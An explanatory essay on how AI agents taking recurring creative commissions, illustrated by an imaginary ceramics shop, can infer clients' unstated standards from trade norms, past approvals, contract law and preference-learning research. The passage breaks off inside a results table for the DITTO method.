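# Inferring a client's unstated standards in creative work commissioned from AI agents

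## What a brief leaves out, and why

A commission is an order for work that does not exist yet, such as a logo for a café, a cover for a novel, or next month's photographs for an online shop. The client is whoever places the order, and the brief is the client's written or spoken instructions for that order. Whether the brief is dozens of pages or a line in an email, clients judge the finished work by more than the brief contains. An unstated standard is a requirement that the client will hold the work to but has not put in the brief.

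The idea also applies outside design. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests AI agents on requirements "that users expect but never explicitly state". In one example, someone at a medical appointment asks an agent to turn on Do Not Disturb on their phone. An agent that silences every call follows the instruction literally, but also blocks calls from emergency contacts.

Clients now place many creative orders with AI agents. Such an agent is a language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text, and often images) connected to tools such as an image generator, a photo editor and a folder of earlier files. It can use these to complete a job with several steps by itself. Half of US marketing agencies use agentic AI to do marketing work, according to Forrester's *Nine In 10 US Marketing Agencies Use AI To Cut Costs* (2026). In *Marketing's upper middle embraces AI creative production*, Bradley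 (2026) describes large-scale AI production becoming ordinary outside the largest advertisers.

In a recurring monthly order, the client sends the brief and that month's list of products. The agent reads them, along with any notes and files from earlier months, then makes and delivers the images. The client approves some, edits some and rejects the rest, perhaps with a comment. The underlying model usually doesn't change between orders, so a correction helps next month only if the agent's builders have set it up to store corrections and read them before the next order.

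### The ceramics shop

An imaginary shop sells handmade ceramics online and orders forty product images from an AI agent every month. Its whole brief is "square, plain light background", but the owner also judges the images by four standards the brief doesn't mention.

| Standard | Kind | An image that follows the brief and fails |
|---|---|---|
| Glaze colour matches the object | Trade standard | A green bowl comes out bluish, and buyers send it back |
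| Backgrounds are warm grey | House standard | The background is pure white |
| No hands appear | Taste | A hand holds the mug against a plain light background |
| The image crops to the shop's banner | Constraint of use | The vase fills the square, and the wide banner cuts off its neck |

A trade standard is one that most professionals in the field would apply for any client. A house standard belongs to one organisation, and a competent photographer new to the shop could not guess it. Taste is a personal preference on which competent professionals legitimately differ, although they agree on other criteria. The banner crop is a fourth kind of requirement. It comes from where the image will appear, so anyone who looked at the shop's web page could work it out.

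Volume makes the omissions expensive. An agent that misses the warm grey misses it forty times in one delivery.

Clients also leave some things out of a brief because they have no standard for them. *MAIA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps lay people write briefs for artists. It tracks eight things a visual brief can settle: subject, composition, lighting, colour palette, style, purpose, dimensions and file format. The shop's four words settle the shape and about half of the palette. The owner will have no view on some of the rest, such as which side the light comes from. The system therefore has a separate label for points the client leaves to the artist's discretion, and it stops asking about a point once it has that label.

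### How good real briefs are

Most of the evidence comes from advertising, and much of it from BetterBriefs, a consultancy founded by two former agency strategists, Matt Davies and Pieter-Paul von Weiler. Their 2021 survey covered 944 marketers (the client side) and 786 people in agencies, according to Campaign Canada. Of the marketers, 80% thought they wrote good briefs, and 10% of creative agencies agreed, according to *One third of marketing budgets could be wasted* (2021), a summary by the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising, a British trade body. When asked whether the briefs gave clear strategic direction, 78% of marketers and 5% of agencies said they did.

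These findings call for caution, partly because BetterBriefs trains people to write briefs and so gains from bad news about them. The marketers were rating their own work, and an agency whose work a client has just rejected has reason to blame the brief. The questions also concerned campaign strategy rather than details such as the background colour of a product shot. Still, some of the criticism comes from clients themselves. In the same 2021 research, which IPA's *How has AI impacted the brief?* revisits, a third of marketers thought poorly of the last three briefs they had been involved in. The Association of National Advertisers, which represents the client side in the United States, surveyed over 900 client and agency executives in 2025. Both groups ranked a tight brief as the greatest help to good creative work and a poor brief as the greatest hindrance. LBBOnline's *Clear Creative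 Briefs Are No1 Enabler of Effective Creative* reports little progress on quality since the association's 2017 study.

Two less famous findings bear more directly on unstated standards. In the BetterBriefs research, 88% of agencies were not clear how clients evaluate their work (The Drum, 2023). IPA's *Global study highlights issues obstructing the development of creative ideas* describes a follow-up survey of 1,034 people from clients and agencies, in which only 10% agreed that their organisations always judge ideas against clearly defined criteria. Just 15% of marketers said their organisations always use the brief when they evaluate ideas, while 84% said personal opinion has a big impact on the decision. An idea typically took five rounds of work to reach approval, compared with three in British research from 2007.

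Taken at face value, these answers mean that even a perfect reader of briefs would often fail. Some of the client's standards are only in the client's head or came up in a conversation the agency never heard, and others may not exist until the client sees the work. *Brief2Design* (2026) reports interviews with designers who received requests of widely varying clarity and found it a substantial burden, early in a job, to work out what was missing.

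### Why standards go unstated

The simplest reason a brief omits a standard is that the client thinks it is obvious. Someone who orders a photograph of a green bowl wouldn't normally add that the bowl should look green. Linguists regard such omissions as a common feature of human language, according to the literature review in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). Conversation would be tedious without them. The agent should therefore know the trade and apply its standards without asking, since a question about whether glaze colours should be accurate could make the client doubt its competence.

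The available figure for how often models meet unstated requirements comes from software. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that when prompts left requirements out, models met them by default 41.1% of the time. Newer models probably do better. A more lasting problem is that underspecified prompts were twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording. A client who orders every month will see several such changes, and an agent that met a standard by default in March may miss it in April. Even obvious standards are therefore worth recording in the agent's own notes and checking before delivery.

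Other standards stay out of the brief because the client cannot put them into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, writing in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may have an entirely wrong theory of how she does it. Polanyi argued that people rely on the parts of a thing, such as muscle movements or the features of a face, while attending to the whole, and so do not know the parts in themselves. The British police of the time had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others. A witness who had failed to recognise a man's photograph might still pick him out at an identification parade.

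The shop owner is in much the same position with her warm grey. She would reject a cool grey at a glance, but if asked to describe the right one, she might sincerely but wrongly say "off-white". An agent that relied on that description would do worse than one that had never asked. The agent can avoid this by working from things she can recognise, such as images she has already approved or two backgrounds shown side by side.

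Examples also have a weakness. In *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing*, Polanyi (1964) argued that defining something by pointing at instances leaves a gap that the learner has to cross by his own intelligence, and that what a pupil must find by trial and error is what the teacher could not tell him. Twenty approved photographs do not specify whether the owner liked the grey, the soft shadow or the empty space around the pot.

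But other people can sometimes put a person's tacit knowledge into words. In experiments that Polanyi cites, psychologists gave people electric shocks after certain nonsense syllables. The subjects came to anticipate the shocks but could not correctly name the syllables that set them off. The experimenters could, because they had the list. An agent with two years of approved images is more like the experimenters than the subjects, because it can measure the background in each image.

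Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, have tried to measure how much of a preference words can carry. They collected 2.8 million texts together with the verdicts that readers, editors and judges had passed on them, and split the preference for a text $X$ into four parts:

$$P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + \epsilon(X)$$

$V$ is what a program can check, such as whether an experiment can be reproduced. $A$ is what a written criterion can capture, such as whether a paper includes comparisons with suitable rivals. $T$ is the remaining shared preference, for instance for elegant presentation, and $\epsilon$ is noise and personal preference. To estimate $T$, the researchers trained one model directly on the texts and verdicts and compared its predictions with those of models given only scores on the criteria. Written criteria and program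 checks together could capture at least 85% of the shared preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61 to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review.

The study includes no images, and it does not analyse $\epsilon$, the term that would contain a single owner's dislike of hands. Its written criteria came from an automated search through thousands of examples, so they show what somebody could say about a preference, and a busy client will say much less. This is fairly encouraging for an agent, which can put some of the client's preferences into words for them. But the more weight the researchers gave to written criteria in a model of preference, the more of the unwritten part they lost. An agent that has written "warm grey" in its notes should therefore keep the approved images too.

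Clients also leave standards out because writing them down takes effort. The owner knows that her banner is wide and shallow, but to put it in the brief she would have to look up the dimensions, explain which part of the square image survives the crop, and remember to update the brief when the web page changes. The agent can do this writing for her. It can read the page template and any brand guidelines, draft the rule, have the owner confirm it once, and reuse it every month, so a few minutes of her time serve 480 images a year. But Yang and colleagues found that specifying every requirement did not consistently help, because models follow only so many instructions at once and requirements can conflict.

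Finally, a client may discover a standard only on seeing a draft. The owner had no opinion about hands until a draft showed one. Gasson, in *Design Emergence*, argues that very few design goals can simply be stated and agreed, and that designers learn of new requirements as they test a design with its users. In the 2021 BetterBriefs research, 60% of marketers said they used the creative process to clarify their strategy. A Malaysian agency head quoted in Marketing-Interactive's *What creative agencies in Malaysia really need from marketers* recalls a property developer who at first wanted only to sell off remaining stock through a channel already chosen. After several conversations, both the objectives and the budget had changed.

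Questions asked in advance will not reliably bring out a preference the client has not yet formed, but a quick early draft will, provided the agent records the client's reaction. Wang and colleagues limit their own system to text because they worry that a polished picture shown too soon may overwrite the client's half-formed idea. The risk seems serious for a book illustration but small for a photograph of an existing mug.

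The agent sees only that the brief omits a standard, not which of these causes explains the omission, and several can apply at once. The owner may also think warm grey is obvious, because every picture on her site has it.

### Briefs written by AI

The effort of writing a brief is probably not the main obstacle, because clients can now use chatbots and their briefs still leave things out. In a survey that Basis Technologies ran in July and August 2026, 56.4% of marketers and agencies said they used AI to build briefs (Bradley, 2026, *Agencies find AI overuse is leading to brief bloat*). Nadja Bellan-White, who runs M&C Saatchi in North America, said 85% of the briefs her clients send are built with AI, and complained of documents hundreds of pages long with plenty of jargon and little vision. Daniel Hinde, founder of a London branding agency, told Creative Bloq in 2026 that nearly 90% of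 the briefs he gets from start-ups are impersonal and identical to what his competitors receive, and that one-person companies ask him for a retail strategy and a content plan.

These percentages are agency heads' impressions of their customers, but the creative director Rafa Soto gives a persuasive explanation in MarketingNews' *'Briefs' hechos con IA, ¿sí o no?* (2026). A brief lists what the client has decided to give up, such as one audience in favour of another, and a chatbot gives up nothing because including everything takes it no effort. Soto grants that a chatbot is better than a busy person at reading the guidelines and sales figures and at finding the legal requirement everyone forgot. That helps with standards that are already written down, but not with a grey the owner cannot name or a dislike she has not yet discovered.

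Long generated briefs also make the stated requirements less trustworthy. Suppose the owner has a chatbot expand her four words into six pages, skims them and sends them to the agent. Page three may include a pure white background and "lifestyle shots" of hands round a mug, because product briefs often do. The agent then has explicit instructions that she never chose, and they contradict two of the standards she will judge the work by.

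## Standards of the trade and the client's own taste

An agent can learn the standards of the trade before its first order, for example from photography manuals, and use them for other shops too. But it has to learn from the owner of the ceramics shop that she dislikes hands in product photographs, because many good photographs include them and another potter might insist on them to show scale.

An agent can go wrong by mistaking a trade standard for the client's taste, or the reverse. If it treats glaze colour as a matter of taste, it can conclude from one careless approval of a bluish bowl that the owner likes bluish bowls. If it treats hands as a trade standard, it will keep giving her what most shops like.

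Knowing a trade standard doesn't guarantee that a model can apply it. In *AUV-Bench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) planted design faults in web pages and showed 12 models the clean and spoiled versions together. To succeed, a model had to pick out the spoiled page, name the right kinds of fault and mark every place they occurred. The best model succeeded in only 24.7% of cases. The test is strict, because one wrongly marked region fails the whole answer, but the result is still one more reason to check finished images before delivery.

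It is not always obvious whether a standard comes from the trade or from the client's own taste. One way to find out is to see whether professionals who judge separately agree on it.

### The Human Creativity Benchmark

Contra, a network of freelance creatives, built a study around this idea. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026), 28 professionals from 13 countries judged AI-made work in five domains: ad images, brand images, product videos, landing pages (the web pages visitors reach from an advert) and desktop apps. Each domain went through three phases: finding a promising direction (ideation), developing it (mockup) and making small corrections to nearly finished work (refinement). The researchers based 93 prompts on professionals' own material, and four AI models answered each one.

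An evaluator compared the four results in all six possible pairs, without seeing the models' names, and chose the better one in each. The evaluator then rated each result from 1 to 5 on prompt adherence (whether it followed the prompt), usability (whether a professional could use it) and visual appeal. Hopkins and colleagues expected the most agreement on prompt adherence, which people can check, and the least on visual appeal. They report 5,940 pairwise choices, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written comments, but the files they released contain only 3,174 choices and 2,247 comments.

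To measure agreement they used Kendall's $W$, which shows how far a group of people put the same things in the same order. If $m$ evaluators rank $n$ works, and $R_i$ is the sum of the ranks given to work $i$, then

$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average of those sums. When five evaluators rank four images identically, the sums are 5, 10, 15 and 20, and $W$ is 1. When their rankings cancel out, every sum is 12.5 and $W$ is 0. Five people ranking at random would still score 0.2 on average, because small groups agree a little by accident. It therefore helps to convert $W$ into the average correlation between two evaluators' rankings, $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, which is zero for random rankings. The table does this for the two domains whose course the researchers describe phase by phase, assuming five evaluators per set, as in the study's design. Its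 last column gives the distance between the best and worst model's average usability rating.

| Domain and phase | Kendall's $W$ | Average correlation | Usability gap between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad images, ideation | 0.345 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Ad images, mockup | 0.436 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Ad images, refinement | 0.549 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Landing pages, ideation | 0.484 | 0.36 | 1.03 |
| Landing pages, mockup | 0.293 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
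| Landing pages, refinement | 0.333 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Agreement among evaluators rose steadily for ad images and fell for landing pages. Hopkins and colleagues attribute the rise to a shift towards things people can check, such as typography, which came up in 3% of comments on ad images at ideation and about 34% at refinement. They attribute the fall to every model producing a working landing page by refinement, which left evaluators to choose by what they liked. The comments suggest a rough order of priorities, in which a result first has to be usable, then has to follow the prompt, and only then is judged against others on looks. One ad image divided the panel, with one reviewer finding it "editorial and stylish" and another finding it heavy and cheap.

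The researchers conclude from this that models should be reliable where professionals agree and steerable where they don't. This is good advice for an agent with clients, but the evidence for it is weaker than one would expect from the number of judgments.

The theory can explain both a rise and a fall in agreement, so it needs a way to predict which will happen. The usability gap is a plausible candidate, because the three cases with the largest gaps also have the most agreement. This fits the idea that professionals agree as long as some of the work fails a trade standard. It fits equally well with the idea that people rank things more consistently when the differences in quality are larger. Even people with identical taste would probably rank four almost equally good landing pages differently.

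The panels were also small, with about five people per domain, and their ratings were often unreliable. Hopkins and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, for each model in each domain and phase. Of the 60 values, 22 are below 0.1, and 12 of those are negative. Only one is above 0.67, a customary minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. These figures slightly understate the evaluators' agreement, since they may all have preferred one model's pages while disagreeing about which of that model's pages was best. Still, average alpha for ad images falls from 0.25 to 0.06 at mockup before rising to 0.30, so it doesn't show the steady increase seen in $W$.

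The three scales also overlap. In the refinement phase, usability and visual appeal scores correlated at 0.82, so evaluators were probably basing both partly on one overall impression. The researchers say evaluators consistently agreed more on prompt adherence than on visual appeal, but their table reports reliability by model and phase, not by scale.

### Stable taste or inconsistency

A more basic problem is that Hopkins and colleagues report no case of an evaluator judging the same work twice. When two designers disagree about an image, they may have different but stable tastes, or one of them may have been tired or nearly indifferent and would have answered differently another time. One round of judgments isn't enough to tell these cases apart. The $\epsilon$ in Spangher and colleagues' equation has the same ambiguity because it combines noise with personal preference. An agent can learn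 a stable taste, but if it learns from inconsistent judgments, it will write down rules the client doesn't have.

Two other studies confirm that designers disagree a lot. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) asked 20 professional designers to compare the same 600 pairs of AI-made phone screens. Any two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance, and alpha was 0.25. They agreed most on forms, at 72%, and least on screens such as logins and media players, at 54 to 57%. Forms have a clear purpose, so this somewhat supports the idea that shared standards follow function. Thirteen of the designers explained their choices on the most evenly divided pairs. Some liked light themes and others dark ones, and some wanted calm screens while others wanted more information.

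In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two panels of five designers ranked AI-made graphic designs on nine criteria. Agreement was measured with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was highest (0.224) on whether the words requested in the prompt appeared correctly and lowest (0.103) on colour harmony, which means that two designers agreed on 61% of pairs for the first criterion and 55% for the second. Typographic craft, meaning the choice and spacing of the letters, scored only 0.119. So a client who complains about "typography" could be referring to a trade standard or to taste, and the agent needs to find out whether a word was misspelt or the client disliked the font.

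The gap between these criteria is in the direction Hopkins and colleagues would predict, but it isn't wholly independent confirmation, because Zhu and colleagues also recruited their designers through Contra and the two studies share authors. Also, different panels judged the correctness of the words and the craft of the letters, using different prompts.

Zhu and colleagues also try to identify the kind of disagreement they have found. They reasoned that if designers belonged to camps with opposed tastes, majority votes should often form circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Random rankings would produce a circle for 21% of prompts. The designers' rankings produced one for between 6 and 15%, depending on the criterion, and the researchers conclude that there were no camps, only a weak shared order plus individual noise. This conclusion seems too strong. Suppose three designers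 on a panel of five love minimalism and two hate it, and each side ranks consistently. The three win every vote, so no circle appears. What the researchers call noise could also be each designer's own stable taste. One designer on each panel stood out as the usual dissenter, and a model trained on everyone's pooled choices would poorly serve a client who shared that designer's taste, because pooling averages out individual differences.

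Neither study tested whether people would repeat their judgments. In *DesignPref* each designer judged each pair once, though Peng and colleagues noticed designers changing their answers while deciding. *DesignPref* does offer indirect evidence that some of the disagreement between designers is stable. A model trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's other choices correctly 60.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on the choices of all 20. If individual differences were pure noise, training on one designer's choices would give no advantage. But the gain was only about 65 more correct predictions out of 2,400.

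Better evidence comes from psychology. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women, mostly psychology students, rate 100 abstract paintings and then rate them again a week later. The second round makes it possible to separate three things: how far people agree about a painting, how far one person's liking for it departs from everyone else's in the same way both times, and error. In the group told to follow their own taste, the variance due to the paintings themselves was 0.460 and the variance due to the particular pairing of person and painting was 1.342. The private share of taste is then

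$$\frac{1.342}{1.342+0.460} \approx 0.74$$

with error kept out of the sum. Two different people's ratings of the paintings had a correlation of only about 0.2, but one person's ratings a week apart had a correlation of 0.71. For men's faces, which the same women also rated, the private share was 0.36.

So people can disagree with one another a great deal and still be fairly consistent with themselves. It is uncertain how far this applies to commissioned work. Leder and colleagues asked students what they liked, with no product to sell, and a week is short enough for people to remember some of their answers. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports the one longer check on AI-made images, in which one annotator rated a set of images again after six months. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.54 on weighted kappa, a measure that corrects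 for chance and penalises large changes more than small ones. Most changes were one step on the scale. The check covered only one person, but six months is a realistic interval for a shop that orders every month.

For the ceramics shop, I take these numbers to mean that the owner's dislike of hands is probably real and lasting, though any one of her verdicts could have gone the other way.

### Satisfaction clauses

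Courts have had to draw a similar line, because contracts often say that the buyer doesn't have to pay unless satisfied. In *Gibson v. Cranage*, decided by the Michigan Supreme Court in 1878, a father had reluctantly ordered an enlarged portrait of his dead daughter, on the understanding that he could refuse it if he didn't like it. He rejected it and could not clearly say why. The seller had the picture altered, but the father refused to look at it again until the trial. Justice Marston accepted that the portrait might have been excellent but ruled for the father, because the agreement made him "the only person who had the right to decide". Marston also saw nothing suspicious in a buyer who, like the shop owner with her grey, cannot point out the defects.

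A century later, General Motors rejected the aluminium walls of an addition to a car plant in Indiana because the finish looked uneven in bright sunlight and from a sharp angle. The contract gave the owner the final say on "artistic effect", but the federal appeals judge Posner (1983) upheld a verdict for the supplier in *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc*. Courts ask whether a reasonable buyer would have been satisfied when a contract concerns commercial quality or fitness for use, which other knowledgeable people can judge. They ask only whether the buyer's dissatisfaction is honest when the contract concerns "personal aesthetics or fancy".

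Posner reasoned that courts should supply the term the parties would have chosen if they had foreseen the dispute. A seller of pig iron would not agree to let the buyer reject it for its ugly shape, but someone who orders a portrait wants it to satisfy his own taste, not a jury's. A supplier who accepted the risk of a buyer's whims would charge more, and General Motors had little reason to pay extra for a beautiful factory wall.

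The complaint about the walls was only about how they looked, but the court still applied the reasonable buyer's standard. Whether something counts as taste therefore depends on what the work is for, as well as on which feature the client objects to. Glaze colour is also a matter of appearance, but buyers rely on it, and any competent photographer could judge whether the colour in a photograph matches the bowl. If the same owner ordered a painting of the bowl for her living room, she alone would decide whether the colour was right.

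The comparison is limited because a court decides who pays after a relationship has broken down, while an agent is trying to get next month's order. A client can still reject work unreasonably, and the supplier in Indiana had to go to court for its last $23,000. The legal distinction can help an agent decide whether to look for a standard in the trade or in the client's own taste, but it doesn't entitle the agent to overrule her.

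The Indiana case also shows a risk in learning from a client's approvals and rejections. General Motors approved the replacement walls, although there was evidence that they had the same stripes. An agent that studied only the company's decisions would have found no consistent rule about stripes. For the same reason, a client's acceptance is an unreliable way to score an agent's work.

### The legal order of evidence

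Commercial law also ranks the sources that fill gaps in an agreement. The ranking is in section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that US states enact as their own law. The table follows the version in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014) and lists the strongest source first.

| Source | Meaning | In the ceramics shop |
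|---|---|---|
| Express terms | What the parties agreed in words | "Square, plain light background" |
| Course of performance | Repeated conduct under the present agreement, which the other side knew about and accepted | The owner looks at this month's first ten images and accepts their soft shadows |
| Course of dealing | Conduct in earlier transactions that gives both sides a common understanding | Two years of approved images on warm grey |
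| Usage of trade | A practice so regular in the trade that people may expect it | Colours match the object |

The code requires the sources to be read as consistent wherever that is reasonable, so the ranking applies only when they conflict. "Light background" is compatible with warm grey, so the past orders make the brief more precise. If most online sellers use pure white, that is a usage of trade, and the shop's two years of grey outrank it. If this month's brief asks for pure white, that express term outranks the past orders.

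The code may not cover an order for digital images, but two of its rules are still useful as a model. Conduct counts as a course of performance only if the other party knew what was being done and had a chance to object. An owner who approves forty thumbnails with one click has not knowingly accepted a bluish glaze, so the agent shouldn't let that approval outrank the trade standard. Conduct can also show that the parties have dropped a written term. If the brief has said "white" for six months and the owner has knowingly approved grey each time, the word may be left over from an old template.

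The ranking works less well for the six-page chatbot brief. The owner would normally be legally bound by the brief, but an agent has good reason to doubt any term that contradicts what she has approved over two years.

The agent also gets its evidence in almost the reverse order of the ranking. On the first job it has only the brief and its knowledge of the trade. Each later order adds evidence that outranks the trade's habits, and the agent should let that evidence override the default choices that worked well in the first month. The four sources may contain nothing about hands until the owner sees one and objects.

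### Briefs as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) connects this body of law to AI. Economists have long studied how one person, the principal, gets another, the agent, to act in the principal's interest. In theory, the two could sign a contract that states what to do in every situation, which *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) calls a complete contingent contract. Real contracts are nearly always incomplete, perhaps necessarily. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the objective a designer gives an AI system is incomplete in the same way, because it leaves out things that people value. Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and social norms outside the contract help to fill them. They therefore propose research on AI that can connect an incomplete instruction to those laws and norms, as people do.

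A brief fits this description well. The argument explains why a longer brief is not a complete solution, and why an agent that knows the customs of the trade can do good work from a four-word brief. But it is an analogy and a research agenda, written about reward functions, the numerical goals that developers set for a system. Present-day language models know a great deal about norms from their training text, so part of what the agenda called for already exists.

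The analogy also weakens because a human contractor who ignores an obvious implied term risks losing money or reputation, while an AI agent faces neither risk unless its builders make the client's dissatisfaction count in training. More importantly, filling a gap as Posner did assumes that the parties would have agreed on something if they had thought about it. That is plausible for glaze colour but doubtful for hands, about which the owner had no opinion before she saw the draft. The external structure also gives the least help here, because courts decline to say what a buyer should have liked when a contract depends on personal taste.

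## Inferring standards from the client's existing work

When the brief leaves a point open and the trade has no rule for it, the agent can look at what the client accepted before. The ceramics shop has two years of approved images, a website and perhaps a page of brand guidelines. The agent collects this material, describes what it has in common, works out which common features the owner cares about, and applies those to products she has never sold before. Software now does much of the collecting and describing, but it is harder to work out which features reflect the owner's standards and which are accidental.

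### Collecting and describing

For each image, the agent should note the date, who made it and what the owner did with it. A photograph she put at the top of her home page is better evidence than one she approved in a batch of forty and never used. Pictures she saved from other potters' shops belong in a separate folder, since she may only have liked the pots, and copying a competitor's look causes other problems. The website's template and any brand guide belong with the approved images, though the guide may be older than the pictures.

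A program can measure some features directly, such as the colour of the background or how much of the frame the pot fills. A language model that accepts images can describe the rest. A checklist helps it describe more than what stands out. For *ViPer*, Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues (2024) asked several language models to list visual attributes and compiled about 500 in 20 categories, such as texture and colour palette.

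*GUIDE* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers a designer's style from existing app screens, so its evidence comes from software. The system lists the colours, fonts, components and effects in the designer's files. A language model then uses these lists and pictures of the screens to write four versions of a style document. The designer picks from drafts based on these versions, and the system keeps the version used for the chosen draft. This is a sensible precaution, because the same few screens can usually be interpreted in more than one way.

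The agent has to study the client's existing work even if its model has prior knowledge of the brand. *ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's knowledge of a company's design language is about as good as the company's public documentation of it, and a small pottery has no such documentation.

### Standards and accidents

Suppose every background in the folder is warm grey. The owner may insist on it, or she may accept any light background and happen to have received grey ones. Before looking at the folder, the agent gives a probability of 0.2 to "always warm grey" and 0.8 to "any light background". If she accepts any light background, warm grey would turn up in one shoot out of four. After $n$ independent shoots, all in warm grey, Bayes' rule gives

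$$P(\text{always warm grey}) = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times (1/4)^n}$$

For three shoots this is 0.2/0.2125, or 0.94. If there were a hundred features like this one, twenty would be real standards and hold in all three shoots. Of the other eighty, one in 64 would also hold in all three by luck, or 1.25 on average. So about 20 of every 21.25 features that pass the test would be real.

A dozen images from a single shoot are much weaker evidence. The photographer hung one roll of paper that morning, so all twelve backgrounds come from one choice and count as one observation, which raises the probability only to 0.50. An agent that counted them as twelve observations would be more than 99.9999% sure. Agents should therefore count decisions rather than files, using dates, photographers' names and file data to work out which images belong together. Forty images that an agent generated from one prompt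 also count as one observation.

The result depends heavily on the one-in-four figure. If nine shoots in ten used warm grey anyway because it was fashionable, three grey shoots would raise the probability only from 0.20 to 0.26. The relevant rate is how often the people or programs that made these particular images choose warm grey when nobody asks for it. AI models have such habits. According to Anthropic's *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it to explore*, Claude picks one of a few favourite looks if the user gives it no direction.

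This can mislead an agent that works for the same client every month. Once it has decided on warm grey, it delivers only that, and the owner approves the images whether she insists on grey or merely tolerates it. After a year the folder holds 480 more grey images, but the agent knows no more about which is true than it did at the start. It should keep its own output separate from work that other people made or that the owner chose from real alternatives.

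The prior probability matters too. Few clients care which way shadows fall. If the agent gives "shadows always fall to the left" a prior of 0.02 and keeps the other figures the same, three matching shoots raise the probability only to 0.57. An agent that checks hundreds of such features will find several that hold by chance.

Lee and colleagues trained a model to tell real app screens from imitations. The real screenshots included the phone's status bar, so the model could identify them without using the design. The researchers cropped 10% off the top and bottom of every image to remove this clue. An agent can look for similar accidental patterns by asking what else the approved images share. If they all came from one photographer in one studio, the grey may come from the studio rather than the owner's preference. If the grey stayed through a change of photographer and a change from dark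 bowls to white ones, the owner probably wants it.

### What approved work leaves out

Dislikes are especially hard to infer from approved work, because it seldom shows what the client refused. None of the shop's approved images shows a hand, but most product photographs don't show one anyway. Suppose four shoots in five would have no hands even if the owner didn't object to them. Starting from the same prior of 0.2, the agent then learns far less from each shoot about whether she objects to hands than about the grey.

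| Independent shoots | "Always warm grey" | "Never hands" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

An agent would need to see nineteen shoots without hands to reach 0.94. One rejected photograph with the comment "no hands, please" would make the standard clear at once, so an agent should also learn from corrections.

An approval also applies to an image as a whole. Salehi and colleagues give the example of someone who likes cool colours but dislikes pixel art, and must say yes or no to a piece of pixel art in cool colours. Either answer leaves out one of those preferences.

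The study by Lee and colleagues shows how much approved examples can leave open. They call existing screens "partial evidence" of a designer's judgment. Twelve practitioners each worked on two apps that had only two or three existing screens. They designed four new screens for each app, each time choosing one of eight AI-made candidates and editing it, and the system adapted to their choices. Two designers started from the same screens of a learning app but arrived at different styles, one with a light theme and the other with a dark green header. Neither had designed the original app, so they were guessing at someone else's standards, as an agent has to.

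The researchers also tested what kind of evidence improves such guesses. Their scoring model turns each screen into a list of numbers that represents its style, averages the lists for the approved screens, and scores a new screen by its similarity to the average:

$$s(x,R) = \alpha \cos\big(g(x), \bar{z}_R\big) - c$$

Here $g(x)$ is the list for the new screen $x$, $\bar{z}_R$ is the average for the approved set $R$, and $\alpha$ and $c$ adjust the scale. The researchers tried two ways of updating the average as a designer worked. The first added each finished screen to the approved set. The second shifted the average towards the candidate the designer chose and away from those they rejected. On a fixed set of comparisons, the first method didn't help and eventually did slightly worse than leaving the original set alone. The second brought accuracy to 59.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

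That gain is modest, and designers sometimes chose a candidate because it was easy to fix. In a separate test on finished apps, more examples generally did help, with the largest gain between one and three. A plausible explanation is that a few examples are enough to show what is typical of a style, while its limits become clear only when somebody rejects something. For the shop, three photographs from three different shoots are probably more useful than thirty from one.

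### Learning from demonstrations

An agent's builders can pass on what the client's past work contains through a written description, examples in the prompt, or fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods for writing and introduced DITTO, which fine-tunes a model on fewer than ten texts by one person. Fine-tuning normally needs far more examples, and it also needs bad ones if the model is to learn a preference. DITTO uses the model's own outputs as the bad examples.

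The method starts with a short round of ordinary fine-tuning on the person's texts. The model then writes its own answers to the same tasks, and the method ranks each one below the person's version. After training on these comparisons, the model writes new answers and the process repeats. Answers from earlier rounds rank below later ones, and the person's own work ranks above them all.

Take a better text $b$ and a worse text $w$ written for the same task. For any text $y$, let $h(y)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the model in training gives to $y$, minus the logarithm of its probability under a fixed earlier version of the model. Training then reduces

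$$-\log \sigma\big(\alpha\,[h(b) - h(w)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ sets how far the model may move. The model thus becomes more likely to write like the person and less likely to write as it did before.

Shaikh and colleagues tested this on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 authors. They used seven texts from each author for training, and GPT-4 judged which result was closest to the author's writing. They also had 16 people supply four example emails each and judge the results themselves. The table gives the share of head-to-head comparisons each method won, with the first column averaged over the two collections of authors.

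| Method | 20 authors | 16 people's emails |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 77.1% | 68.8% |
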